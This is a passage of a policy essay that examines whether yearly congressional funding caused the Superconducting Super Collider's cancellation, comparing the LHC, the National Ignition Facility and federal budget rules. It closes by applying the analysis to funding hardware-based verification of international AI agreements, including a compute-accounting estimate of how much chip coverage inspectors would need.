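In September 2001 CERN's managers revealed that the LHC would cost 850 million Swiss francs more than the 2.6 billion they had budgeted, an increase of a third. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) gives the main causes:

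| Cause | Extra cost (million Swiss francs) |
|---|---|
| Assembling the magnets | 180 |
| Unplanned magnet prototypes | 150 |
| Outside contractors | 150 |
| Computing | 120 |
| Digging the cavern for one of the detectors | 70 |
| Money that non-members did not provide | 50 |
| A larger CERN share of the detectors | 50 |
| Smaller items | about 80 |

The LHC's cost increase resembled the Super Collider's in many ways. The LHC's budget had no contingency. Only 480 million francs of the increase was for items in the original budget. CERN had expected to absorb the rest in its general spending, much as the Department of Energy left $1.25 billion out of the Super Collider's baseline. The delegates were angry that nobody had warned them.

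The early estimates for the LHC had been political as well. According to Llewellyn Smith in the AIP interview, his predecessor Carlo Rubbia had told the Council that the LHC would cost about 1.9 billion francs. In 1993 the engineers estimated 2.8 billion. The team got this down to about 2.4 billion, partly by redesigning the machine, and then used arguments about inflation to make the gap look smaller. He said of the cost of the experimental halls, "We moved it around, to disguise what was going on." Officials who blame yearly funding for low first estimates have to explain why CERN's managers also gave one under a long-term plan.

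The Council responded by freezing 53 million francs, or 5 percent of CERN's annual budget, and appointing outside reviewers. Physics Today's *CERN Outlines Plan to Pay for LHC* (2002) describes how managers hoped to save about 500 million francs over eight years by running one of the older accelerators for fewer hours, cutting research on future machines and reducing fellowships for visiting scientists. Some 1,200 staff demonstrated against the plan. The reviewers blamed the managers, and Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) reports that CERN adopted a cost-control system like the one the Super Collider's laboratory had struggled to set up.

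CERN also moved the LHC's start from 2005 to 2007, because the magnets were late, and delayed the last payments from 2008 to 2010. The European Investment Bank lent CERN €300 million, according to CORDIS's *CERN to receive 300 million euro loan for development of Hadron Collider*. This was a kind of stretch-out, but it did not put the project's survival in doubt. Hermann Schunck, the Council's vice-president and an official in Germany's research ministry, told Physics Today, "We are not in an SSC situation."

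Much of the money for the LHC's rescue came from other physicists' experiments, which also lost time. According to one CERN scientist, about half of particle physicists did not want to work on the LHC. American physicists who feared that the Super Collider would take money from their research had complained to Congress, but at CERN the dispute stayed within an organisation that had already decided to finish the machine.

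Riordan estimates that the LHC's cost rose more than 50 percent between 1996 and 2009, from 2.8 billion to over 4.3 billion francs, and that the full price was close to $10 billion including labour and partners' contributions. The LHC shows that a project can survive expensive mistakes, but it doesn't show that stable funding was the reason it survived. CERN also had a tunnel, an experienced staff, a smaller machine and partners in more than 20 countries, any of which might have saved the Super Collider.

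### Two projects that Congress paid for yearly

Two later American projects come closer to isolating the effect of yearly funding. Congress refused requests in the 1998 budget to commit the money for them at the start. It paid for both one year at a time instead, and both were completed.

The first was the American share of the LHC. In 1994 a panel under Sidney Drell recommended that the United States join and suggested contributing about $400 million. Llewellyn Smith recalled in the AIP interview that he asked for $1 billion. When the Americans called this outrageous, he pointed out that they had wanted $2 billion from Japan for about a hundred Japanese physicists, while more than 500 Americans had signed up for the LHC. In 1997 the two sides settled on a little over $500 million, with about $200 million for accelerator parts and the rest for the detectors.

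The agreement fixed the amount of this contribution and left overruns at CERN to the member states, so its cost hardly changed. Over ten years it came to about $50 million a year, a tenth of what Congress gave the Super Collider in 1993. American laboratories could also deliver magnets and detector parts one batch at a time. The contribution's completion mainly suggests that yearly funding works well enough for a small, capped commitment.

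The National Ignition Facility is a harder test of whether yearly funding was the cause. Its lasers, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, compress tiny fuel pellets until they undergo nuclear fusion. In the late 1990s the Department of Energy expected the facility to cost about $1.2 billion and be ready in 2003. In 2000 the department raised the estimate to about $2.2 billion, which did not include all of the related research, and moved completion to 2008. The facility opened in 2009.

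In percentage terms, this increase was about as large as the Super Collider's rise from $5.9 billion to $11 billion. Congress complained but kept paying. The facility's main purpose was to help maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions, which fits Kevles's argument about national security. It also belonged to an established laboratory with other work and strong supporters, and in its peak year it needed far less money than the Super Collider.

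| Project | Who voted on the money each year | Official cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Collider | Congress | $5.9 billion, then about $11 billion | Stopped in 1993 |
| Space station | Congress and partner governments | Already rising in 1993 | In orbit from 1998 |
| LHC | CERN Council | 2.8 billion francs, then over 4.3 billion | Found the Higgs boson in 2012 |
| American share of the LHC | Congress | Fixed at a little over $500 million | Delivered |
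| National Ignition Facility | Congress | About $1.2 billion, then about $2.2 billion | Opened in 2009 |

Every project in the table needed its funding approved each year, and at least three of the four that survived became more expensive. The four are not a fair sample, though, since people remember completed machines better than cancelled ones.

### Eighty energy projects

GAO's 1996 review of the Department of Energy's largest projects provides a broader sample. The department ran 80 of them between 1980 and 1996. It completed 15, stopped 31 after spending more than $10 billion on them, and was still working on 34. Of the 46 that had ended, two-thirds were stopped before completion. Of the 35 completed and continuing projects with usable cost figures, 27 were over budget, by an average of more than 70 percent.

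GAO named four underlying causes: the department's changing missions, incremental funding, poor incentives for staff and contractors, and too few people with the skills to oversee the work. Early funding cuts like those that delayed the department's accelerator in Virginia were common. A new accelerator at Fermilab received only 40 percent of the money planned for its first three years, and a security project at a nuclear weapons plant in Texas received 43 percent. Officials blamed these cuts for delays and extra costs on both projects.

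This is decent evidence that yearly funding makes projects slower and more expensive. It is much weaker evidence that yearly funding gets them cancelled. Six projects account for most of the money that the department spent on terminated work:

| Project | Spent ($ billion) | Main reasons for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Gas centrifuge plant, Ohio | 2.8 | Demand for enriched uranium fell |
| Super Collider | over 2 | Rising cost and the federal deficit |
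| Reactor upgrades, South Carolina | 1.7 | The nuclear arsenal was shrinking |
| Clinch River breeder reactor, Tennessee | 1.6 | Fear of spreading plutonium, and weaker prospects for nuclear power |
| Laser enrichment of uranium, California | 1.3 | The department gave up selling enriched uranium |
| New reactor for weapons material | 1.2 | The Cold War ended |

In five of the six cases, the government no longer wanted what the project would produce. For example, the department stopped work on a uranium plant in South Carolina when the building was 90 percent complete, because the reactors that needed its product had shut down. If Congress had provided all the money at the start, the department might have finished some of these projects anyway and wasted more.

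Finishing construction did not guarantee a benefit either. The department completed a $364 million fusion facility in California that never ran because Congress cut its operating funds. It also completed a $234 million nuclear fuel laboratory in Washington State after Congress had ended the programme the laboratory was meant to serve, and used the building for storage and offices. Full funding for construction would not have helped either project.

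The larger problem is that GAO had no comparison group. The department had always paid for its projects incrementally, so completed and cancelled projects had mostly been funded the same way. To find out whether yearly funding raises the risk of cancellation, one would need to know how many similar projects failed when all their money was committed in advance.

GAO offered a contrasting example, a programme to demonstrate cleaner ways of burning coal. Congress provided the whole federal share of $2.75 billion in advance, and companies and other partners eventually put in more than $4.5 billion. Company officials said they would not have wanted to spend heavily in the early years if they had thought the government might pull out. This is good evidence that a firm commitment attracts partners, which the Super Collider badly needed. But the programme consisted of many separate projects, each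 with a sponsor risking its own money. Some projects still ran late and over budget because of environmental reviews and changes of site.

### The case for stopping

Not everyone saw cancellation as a bad outcome, as the comparison so far has assumed it was. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the opposition in the House, accepted that the collider was good science but thought the country could not afford it. In June 1993, as Kevles records, he called the costs "immediate, real, uncontrolled, and escalating" and the benefits "distant, theoretical, and limited". J. Robert Schrieffer, another Nobel laureate in physics, described himself as a "loyal opponent" who admired the field but objected to the collider's price.

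Jeffreys made the economic argument most directly, saying that the useful by-products supporters had promised had to be worth more than what companies would have discovered with the same $11 billion. The best-known example was also doubtful. Officials credited accelerator magnets with making medical MRI scanners possible, but Nicolaas Bloembergen, a pioneer of the underlying science, replied that MRI would be "alive and well today even if Fermilab had never existed".

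Some of Jeffreys's arguments have not lasted. He suggested that much cheaper linear colliders might soon compete with the SSC, but three decades later nobody had built one of comparable reach. He also compared the SSC with an ideal use of the money, but Congress did not give the savings to other physicists.

The opponents' best argument in hindsight is the LHC. American physicists helped find the Higgs boson there for a little over $500 million, whereas finishing the Super Collider would have cost another $9 billion. In the ten years after that discovery, physicists found no other new elementary particle at the LHC. The SSC would have had nearly three times the energy and might have started a decade earlier, so it could have led to a discovery that the LHC didn't, but nobody can say how likely that was.

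Members of Congress could not have counted on this bargain in 1993. CERN had not yet approved the LHC, and Llewellyn Smith told AIP that he would have found the LHC very hard to defend if the Americans had gone ahead with the SSC. Congress therefore helped make the cheaper option possible by cancelling the SSC.

If Congress was right to stop the project, yearly funding was useful because it let members act on bad news about the cost. The project's opponents still had a complaint about yearly funding. Howard Wolpe, a Michigan Democrat, said that officials presented the project to Congress as if it had only two stages, "too soon to tell and too late to stop". On this view, the mistake was to begin without a reliable estimate, which cost $2 billion.

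### How much yearly funding explains

Yearly funding was not enough to end the collider by itself, since the space station and the National Ignition Facility were also funded yearly and survived despite serious problems of their own. The rival explanations are also insufficient by themselves, because other projects survived the same weaknesses. The LHC was completed even though its managers lost control of its costs, the station was built despite a weak scientific case, and the United States built the National Ignition Facility largely alone.

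If Congress had appropriated the whole federal share of $5.6 billion by 1991, the collider would probably have survived the autumn of 1993, assuming the same people held the same opinions. Nearly $4 billion would still have been unspent that October, and a House majority looking for savings would certainly have noticed. Under yearly funding, the House only had to refuse new money to end the project. To take back money already appropriated, it would have needed a new law, which meant winning over the Senate and either the President or enough votes to override a veto. The Senate had just voted to keep the collider, and President Clinton was asking for it to continue.

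The collider would not have been permanently safe. Without the stretch-out, it would have cost about $9.5 billion to $10 billion. The federal money and $1 billion from Texas would have covered two-thirds of that. Unless Japan or someone else had paid the rest, the builders would have had to ask Congress for about $3 billion more in the later years of construction. That would still have been an easier request than the one for $9 billion in 1993, because most of the machine would already have been built.

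This story is weakest in assuming that Congress would have provided more than $5 billion at once in 1991. Congress might well have refused, especially after the Department of Energy had just raised its estimate by more than $2 billion. In that case, requiring full funding would have prevented the failure by keeping the project from starting or by forcing the physicists to propose something smaller.

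Yearly funding was therefore a serious aggravating factor but not the root cause of the cancellation. It added perhaps a third of the cost increase, gave foreign governments a reason to wait, and let the House end a project that the Senate and the President still supported. The House wanted to end it because of the deficit, the end of the Cold War, the project's management and its rising price.

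## Budget rules that commit the money first

If Congress had voted all the federal money before construction began, the House could not have ended the collider by refusing one year's instalment. The federal government already has a rule meant to get Congress to vote all the money up front. It is in Circular A-11, the instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to agencies on preparing their budget requests. Appendix J, *Principles of Budgeting for Capital Asset Acquisitions* (2025), covers land, buildings, equipment, software and weapons that the government will use itself.

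The appendix governs what the President asks for, but Congress can ignore it. In the 1950s, Congress imposed a similar rule on the Defense Department's weapons purchases because it wanted to see their total cost. Civilian agencies have been much laxer. In 2000, GAO reviewed their unfinished projects and found $176 billion worth, of which only about 12 percent had full funding.

### What each vote commits

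An appropriation normally counts against the budget when it allows an agency to commit money, even if the Treasury pays the bills years later. Suppose a laboratory costs $1,000 million and its builders need $100 million, $300 million, $400 million and $200 million in four successive years. The table shows how much would count against the budget each year under four arrangements, all of which pay the builders on this schedule.

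| Arrangement | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | What Congress must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental funding | 100 | 300 | 400 | 200 | Vote yes four times |
| Full funding | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Vote yes once |
| Two useful segments | 400 | 0 | 600 | 0 | Vote yes twice, with something usable after the first |
| Advance appropriations | 100 | 300 | 400 | 200 | Vote yes once, then leave the law alone |

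Incremental funding and advance appropriations produce identical budget figures, but if a later Congress does nothing, work stops under incremental funding and continues under advance appropriations.

### Full funding and useful segments

Under OMB's first principle, an agency may not commit any money to a project until Congress has appropriated enough to complete a useful segment of it. If the project cannot be divided into useful segments, Congress has to fund the whole project first. OMB also tells agencies to keep segments as small and short as practicable.

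The collider would have come under the clause for projects that cannot be divided. Under the 1991 baseline, Congress would have had to appropriate $5.6 billion at once, when the President was requesting $21.8 billion for the entire energy and water bill. The plan also relied on $1.7 billion in foreign money that no country had promised, so the department would have had to choose much earlier between getting firm commitments and asking Congress for that money too.

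Full funding helps contractors plan their workforce and accept a fixed price. Defense and budget officials also told GAO that programmes funded in instalments suffer more often from across-the-board cuts, like those that took several million dollars from the collider in 1990.

The main weakness of committing the money first is that it covers only the estimated cost. OMB suggests that senior officials review projects that miss their cost or schedule goals by more than 10 percent, and these officials can change the project or end it. The collider's construction contractors had passed that threshold by August 1992, so the project would probably have qualified for a review. But a review requires reliable accounts, which the laboratory did not have.

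A fully funded project also carries a large unspent balance for years, and appropriators dislike such balances. In *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Bill, 1998* (1997), the House Committee on Appropriations complained that the Energy Department's solar and renewable programmes were holding $281 million, more than a year's funding, and told the department to consider such balances when distributing a cut. The committee was objecting to slow spending on research, but a half-built collider with $4 billion in its account would have attracted far more attention.

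### Advance appropriations

With an advance appropriation, Congress votes the money now, but the money becomes available and counts against the budget in a stated later year. In its request for 2001, the Bureau of Prisons asked for $40 million to plan five prisons and prepare the sites, and for an advance appropriation of $638 million, available in 2002, to build them.

This arrangement seems well suited to an indivisible project. In 1991, Congress could have voted the collider's whole federal share and assigned each part to the year when the builders needed it, including the peak in spending in the mid-1990s. Navy officials who wanted to buy ships this way conceded that the method was a "legislatively locked-in counterpart to incremental funding", according to *Defense Procurement*, a 2007 report by the Congressional Research Service.

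Budget officials see two problems with it. Only the first year's part counts when Congress makes the decision, so the project looks cheap next to rivals whose full cost is counted. The later parts then take up room in future budgets that committees will want for other things. In 2001 the House Appropriations Committee said it was "dismayed" by the Navy's idea and tried to forbid the Defense Department from proposing it, but the final law left out the ban.

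OMB has also become less favourable to advance appropriations. In the version of Appendix J that CRS quoted in 2007, OMB told agencies to propose a mix of regular and advance appropriations when a project cost too much to fund in one year. The 2025 version still defines advance appropriations but no longer recommends them for such projects, and directs agencies to pooled accounts instead. Another part of the circular, *Policies, Laws, and Other General Requirements for Budget Estimates* (2025), forbids agencies to request advance appropriations merely to move a normal year's costs into the next year.

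### Paying for the plans first

OMB advises agencies to fund planning separately from construction. Planning includes designs, geological studies and prototypes, and is meant to show what a project will cost before anyone commits to building it. An agency should not request construction money unless it will be ready to award a contract in the year the money arrives.

This rule might have made the most difference to the collider. The House voted to start construction in June 1989, before the redesign that helped raise the estimate from $5.9 billion to $8.25 billion. If Congress had paid only for design and magnet development until the redesign was finished, its first vote on construction would have been on the higher figure. Congress appropriated about $370 million for the project outside construction from 1988 to 1991, so getting the new estimate first would have been fairly cheap compared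 with the $2 billion eventually spent on the project.

Waiting costs money because prices rise in the meantime, and the planning money is lost if Congress rejects the project. A planning stage helps only if the agency reports what it learns. The Department of Energy gave Congress a much lower cost estimate for the collider than its own independent estimators had calculated.

### Pooled accounts for lumpy purchases

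OMB's fourth principle addresses "lumpiness", the large, temporary jumps in an agency's budget that can create a bias against projects that deserve funding. OMB encourages agencies to put their capital purchases into one or a few shared accounts, where the total may stay roughly level because spending on one project rises as spending on another falls.

This works best with many projects of similar size. If one project dominates the account, the total will rise and fall with it. In 1997 the House committee noted that a proposed neutron source would need close to $300 million a year at its peak, about 14 percent of what it was recommending for the department's science account, and asked which other programmes would shrink to make room. The collider would have needed several times as much as the neutron source.

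GAO suggested a stronger version, in which a department-wide fund borrows from the Treasury, buys the asset and rents it to the office that needs it. The rent repays the loan with interest. The Army Corps of Engineers has a revolving fund that works somewhat like this on a small scale. The conference agreement in the House of Representatives' *Making Appropriations for Energy and Water Development* (1997) allowed the Corps to use the fund to extend an office in Alaska and recover the cost through yearly fees. But the tenant still needs an appropriation each year to pay the rent. It is safe to assume that the tenant of an office building will get one, and someone else can use the rooms if the tenant leaves, but a collider has only one possible tenant.

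Pooling can also make it harder to see what Congress has paid for. In 1995 Congress approved $546 million for two military transport ships through a special sealift fund. The Defense Department spread the money over 16 ships, on the grounds that the fund was not tied to particular vessels.

GAO's *Budgeting for Federal Capital* (1996) recommended flexible funds for agencies with good financial management and small, regular capital needs. The collider met neither condition. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented. It thought further action unlikely because up-front funding would need more room under the legal spending caps, and Congress had not raised them.

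### The exception for high technology

GAO accepts yearly instalments for some projects that depend heavily on research and whose outcome is highly uncertain, because the early spending probably produces useful knowledge even if the government never finishes the project. One example in its 2001 report was a $557 million NASA satellite to test Einstein's theory of gravity. The exception is large, since "high technology" projects made up about half of the $155 billion in civilian projects that did not have full funding.

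GAO did not say whether the collider would have qualified. Its magnets were experimental, and what engineers learned from them was useful for later colliders.

But the tunnel was mostly ordinary construction, and digging it produced no evidence about where particles get their mass. Of the nearly $1.6 billion that Congress appropriated up to 1993, about $900 million was for construction. The exception therefore fits the magnet research much better than it fits the project as a whole. Congress could have paid for the research year by year and required full funding before digging began.

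A broader exception would make it easiest for agencies to avoid stating and funding the full cost of their most uncertain projects, which are the ones most likely to go over budget.

### What instalments would have done to the Navy

Paying in instalments allows more projects to start with this year's money. To show the later effects, GAO modelled the Navy's plan to buy 37 ships from 2001 to 2006 for $44.4 billion as if Congress paid for each ship over several years.

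The table shows a simplified version, which splits the cost of each year's ships into three equal yearly payments. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Full funding | Three instalments | Of which for ships started earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9.4 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 2002 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 2003 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| 2005 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
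| 2007–08 | 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The Navy needs $6.3 billion less in the first year. After that, the yearly totals are close to what they would have been under full funding, but most of the money goes to ships that an earlier Congress started. If the Navy's needs change in 2003, Congress can redirect only $2.2 billion without leaving ships unfinished, compared with the whole $6.6 billion under full funding.

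GAO expected that the Navy would be tempted to spend the early savings on more ships, and in its second scenario the Navy adds 13. The Navy still needs $6 billion less in the first year, but it needs about $8 billion more over the next five and then owes $10.8 billion for 2007 and 2008. If it pays in five instalments instead of three, the savings last for three years. But by 2006, payments on earlier ships equal 92 percent of what the original plan provided for that year, and payments continue until 2010.

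These scenarios assume that no ship goes over budget. With three instalments and no extra ships, GAO calculated a saving of about $500 million in 2002. The cost of one class of ships had reportedly just risen by $200 million, which would use up 40 percent of that saving.

The Energy Department's budget had a similar problem in the early 1990s. Building the collider took more money each year because of a decision made in 1989. The Navy could have cut back by finishing the ships it had started and ordering fewer new ones, but the department had only one collider. To spend much less, Congress had to slow the project down or end it.

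### The 1998 requests

Four years after the collider was cancelled, Congress had a chance to stop funding the Energy Department's construction projects one year at a time. GAO had recently blamed incremental funding for some of the department's overruns, and OMB told the department to include in its 1998 budget request the full remaining cost of every construction project already under way.

*The Budget for Fiscal Year 1998* states that the change added $1.6 billion to the request and would not affect how the department carried out its programmes. The builders would receive their money on the same schedule as before. The largest item was $876 million for the National Ignition Facility, according to *Appropriations for FY1998*, a guide for Congress (Behrens, 1998). Under the old method, the department would have asked for about $200 million that year. For the American share of the Large Hadron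 Collider (LHC), the department requested $35 million for 1998 and $394 million in advance appropriations for 1999 to 2004.

The department argued that with up-front funding, Congress would see the full cost of each project when deciding on it, and builders could more easily finish on time and within budget. But the administration soon withdrew the request for up-front funding for energy and science projects and kept it only for defence projects, including the National Ignition Facility.

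Congress refused both the up-front construction money and the advance money for the LHC. The House Committee on Appropriations gave several reasons:

- The administration had not consulted Congress before asking for a much larger budget, at a time when Congress was trying to eliminate the deficit.
- The costs of some projects were "still not well defined", so the money would be at risk. The committee made this criticism of the construction request together with a $1 billion plan to pay private companies for cleaning up nuclear sites.
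- The department had more serious problems than incremental funding, which the committee called "one of the lesser concerns". It thought that contractors proposed projects and federal employees then defended them, with nobody checking independently.

The committee's own remedy was to order an independent review by the Army Corps of Engineers of all the department's construction projects in the 1998 bill. It barred spending on new projects until the Corps had validated their cost, schedule and scope.

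The same committee's report also criticised the administration for prolonging the construction of dams and harbours, and raising their cost, by requesting too little money. But the committee wanted larger yearly payments, not a single payment at the start. The final law even told the Corps to build a flood-control project in Louisiana with contracts "which are not to be considered fully funded".

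The committee provided the $35 million for the LHC, but required the energy secretary to report before spending it on the project's total cost, who would cover an overrun, what role Americans would have in managing it, and how the contribution would affect physics in the United States. Behrens had pointed out that the advance money, which averaged $66 million a year, or about a tenth of the high-energy physics budget, could leave less for the rest of the field if that budget stayed level.

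Later events partly support the committee. By 2000 the estimate for the National Ignition Facility had risen by about $1 billion, so the $876 million would have "fully funded" an estimate that was too low by nearly half. But yearly control did not prevent the overrun, and the independent review the committee demanded did not reveal it in time. Both projects were eventually completed, so the committee's refusal did not lead to a cancellation like the Super Collider's.

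### The case for yearly control

CRS gives more general arguments for paying in instalments. Putting the whole price in one year's budget can create a bias against expensive projects, because the cost is visible immediately while the benefits arrive over decades. It can also force other programmes to stop and restart, which makes them more expensive. And nobody can accurately predict the full cost of a project that takes many years to build, so a single appropriation may give a false impression of certainty.

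Both sides also claim to protect the freedom of future Congresses. Supporters of full funding say that instalments limit that freedom, because a new Congress inherits half-built projects and must choose between paying to finish them and wasting what its predecessors spent. Supporters of instalments answer that a new Congress can at least stop a project that has become unnecessary or too expensive.

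Which argument is stronger depends on how far the work has gone. As the collider showed, a project is easiest to stop while most of the money is unspent. Paying in instalments therefore gives later Congresses the most control early in construction, when new cost information is also most likely to emerge.

That is a reason to allow cancellation early, but not to vote on the project's survival every year. Congress could fund the planning, decide once whether to build, and then intervene only if the project missed its goals. This would keep most of the benefit of being able to cancel while reducing the risk that an unrelated budget fight ends the project.

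### Switching research grants to up-front funding

The reverse of the Navy scenarios occurs when an agency moves from instalments to full funding. It has to pay for its old commitments and its new ones at the same time, so it can start fewer projects until it has paid off the old commitments.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had usually paid for multiyear grants one year at a time, out of each year's appropriation. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration directed it to spend half of its remaining grant money for the year on awards paid in full at the start.

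Suppose an agency has $500 million a year and gives four-year grants that each cost $1 million a year. It normally supports 500 grants at once and makes 125 new ones each year. If it switches to paying for every new grant in full at the start, it still owes $375 million on old grants in the first year. The remaining $125 million pays for only 31 new grants. The number rises to 62 in the second year and 94 in the third, and returns to 125 in the fourth. If the agency instead uses half of its new money to pay for grants in full and the other half to fund grants one year at a time, it makes about 78 awards in the first year, a drop of 37.5 percent.

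NIH made fewer new awards in 2025 than in 2024, but it also cancelled and delayed many grants that year for other reasons, so the totals do not show how much of the decline came from up-front funding. Any drop caused by up-front funding should be temporary if the budget holds steady and the agency completes the switch. Nearly all of the harm falls on researchers who apply during the transition, though those who win a grant are better protected if a later budget shrinks.

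### Taking back enacted money

Congress can cancel money it has already appropriated. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the President can propose a cancellation, known as a rescission, and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers it. A rescission bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most legislation needs 60 votes in practice.

In July 2025 Congress used this procedure to cancel about $9 billion, including about $1.1 billion it had appropriated in advance to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting for 2026 and 2027. Advance funding was supposed to protect public broadcasters from yearly political pressure, but the President and narrow majorities in both chambers were able to cancel it.

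The following month President Trump proposed cancelling another $4.9 billion, this time in foreign aid. The fiscal year had only about a month left, so much of the money would expire before the 45 days ended. GAO considers this tactic illegal, but in September the Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep withholding about $4 billion while the case continued. The fiscal year ended four days later.

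This second method works only on money with an expiry date. OMB tells agencies to consider requesting money that stays available for as long as a purchase is expected to take, and Congress often lets construction money remain available until the agency has spent it. A President could delay spending this money but could not simply wait for it to lapse. Signed contracts add some protection because cancelling them means paying settlements.

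In 1993 President Clinton and the Senate both wanted to continue the collider, so neither method would have threatened a fully funded project that autumn. But construction was due to last until at least 1999, through three more congressional elections and a presidential one.

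## Which AI safety and verification investments resemble the collider, and how they are paid for now

Most AI safety work that governments pay for today has little in common with the collider. A testing institute can produce useful results in its first year, and a university can finish one research project whether or not the government pays for the next. Secure data centres are more like the collider, and the closest match is a complete system for checking that states keep to an agreement about AI, because a state that wanted to cheat could use whatever the system left uncovered.

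### Four properties

The smallest useful size of an investment is the least a government can spend and still have something worth the money if funding then stops. For the collider, that was nearly the whole $11 billion. The number of years before first use determines how many budgets and elections a project must get through before anyone can use it. The collider needed at least ten construction budgets.

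Fixed running costs, like the collider's overhead, determine how much a budget cut slows the work. Salvage value is the value left if the project stops.

Only the smallest useful size makes a project indivisible. The other three affect how likely the project is to be stopped and how much its owners lose if it is.

### Equipment for checking an agreement

If the United States and China agreed not to train AI models above a certain size until the models had passed safety tests, each would want evidence about what the other's AI chips were doing. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to check both that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and that nobody is using other chips in secret.

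Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to get this evidence. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies could provide some of it with little preparation. The other three methods use security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A determined state could probably get around this equipment until researchers solve several hard problems, such as how to tell reliably from the copied data that a group of chips ran only the declared task.

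The published estimates of time and money are small compared with the collider's. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof case and checks what the chip is doing. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to develop a similar device. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for grant applications, asked for designs that could be in use within one to five years and preferred those that did not need a new generation of chips.

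Thirty million dollars is about 0.3 percent of the collider's last cost estimate, but it would pay only for a mature prototype. The chip industry would have to turn the prototype into a product, and somebody would have to install it in data centres around the world. Baker and colleagues say owners might also have to replace chips that are too insecure to monitor from the inside. The $30 million therefore resembles the collider's spending on magnet research more than the cost of building the ring.

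Much of the equipment is still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record traffic into and out of a group of chips so that both sides could check it later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, found that the methods closest to use mostly help with monitoring or administrative enforcement. The methods a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and proof that a training run matched its owner's declaration, still required research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in a later 2026 report that even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide worked on technical verification.

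### The last few percent of the chips

One way to rule out a forbidden training run is to account for how a country's chips spend their time. If inspectors can verify nearly all of it, too little remains for a secret run. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". A simplified version shows why partial coverage is worth so little:

months needed for a secret run = R / ((1 − v) × N)

N is the number of chips in the country, v is the share that inspectors can monitor, and R is the size of the forbidden run in chip-months (one chip working for one month). For example, a hypothetical country might have a million chips, and the forbidden run might need 300,000 chip-months, or 100,000 chips for three months.

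| Share of chips monitored | Chips left over | Months needed for a secret run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 3 |
| 95% | 50,000 | 6 |
| 98% | 20,000 | 15 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 30 |

Monitoring the first half of the chips delays a cheater by nine days, while raising coverage from 98 to 99 percent adds fifteen months. The formula exaggerates how easily a cheater could pool unmonitored chips, which might be scattered over many sites, but Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make pooling easier.

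Monitoring also gets harder as training becomes more efficient. The Institute for Progress's 2026 report says that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the same run would need 30,000 chip-months a year later, and a cheat with 1 percent of the chips could finish it in three months instead of thirty. A monitoring system that takes five years to install therefore has to be designed for a much harder task than the one its builders faced at the start. The collider's builders had a fixed target, since a 20 TeV beam would have been as useful to physicists in 2002 as in 1999.

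A verification system also depends on partners more than the collider did. Congress could in principle have paid for the collider without Japan's money, but if the United States monitored all its own chips, it would still know nothing about China's.

### Whether verification can be built in stages

Some builders of verification equipment reject the comparison with an all-or-nothing project. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, argues that verification technology will develop incrementally, becoming harder to fool and more precise. Amodo is building a pilot system that monitors a single rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results even when they are bad. Both firms would gain from more spending on verification,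 but the pilots do show that research can proceed in small steps. The Institute for Progress puts the price of one advanced AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack at over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes at tens of millions.

Scher and Thiergart give a stronger reason to think that verification can come in stages. Physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. In one example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which is enough for answering users' questions but too slow for the chips to contribute efficiently to a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

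*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would allow different verification methods for different groups of chips. States could therefore begin with inspectors and replace some of them with equipment as it matured. But governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into data centres that hold commercial and military secrets. The Institute for Progress expects an agreement made with today's technology to require large-scale inspections or even the closure of data centres. As the equipment improved, a wider range of agreements would gradually become acceptable.

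Parts of the equipment would be useful without any treaty. A company could use them to prove to customers that they were getting the model they had paid for, or to make its models harder to steal. Governments could use them to enforce their own laws. So, unlike the collider, a verification project could be somewhat useful even if only parts of it were finished.

Splitting the money can still do harm. The Institute for Progress essay warns against funding the device through unconnected academic grants, which might produce slow, scattered work that doesn't fit the latest chips. The device needs specialists in chips, cryptography and tamper-proofing to work on one design, so a tenth of the team would probably achieve much less than a tenth of the result.

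Another objection is that the finished equipment might measure the wrong thing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts can check against objective standards. Inspectors had to tell apart two Russian missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which was banned. There is no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does.

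The objection does not apply to counting chips or estimating the size of a training run, because chips and electricity are physical too. It is much more serious for an agreement about what models can do. Baker and colleagues accept that even a perfectly verified technical rule might not address the danger it was written for. States could finish an expensive system for limiting large training runs and then find that smaller runs had become dangerous.

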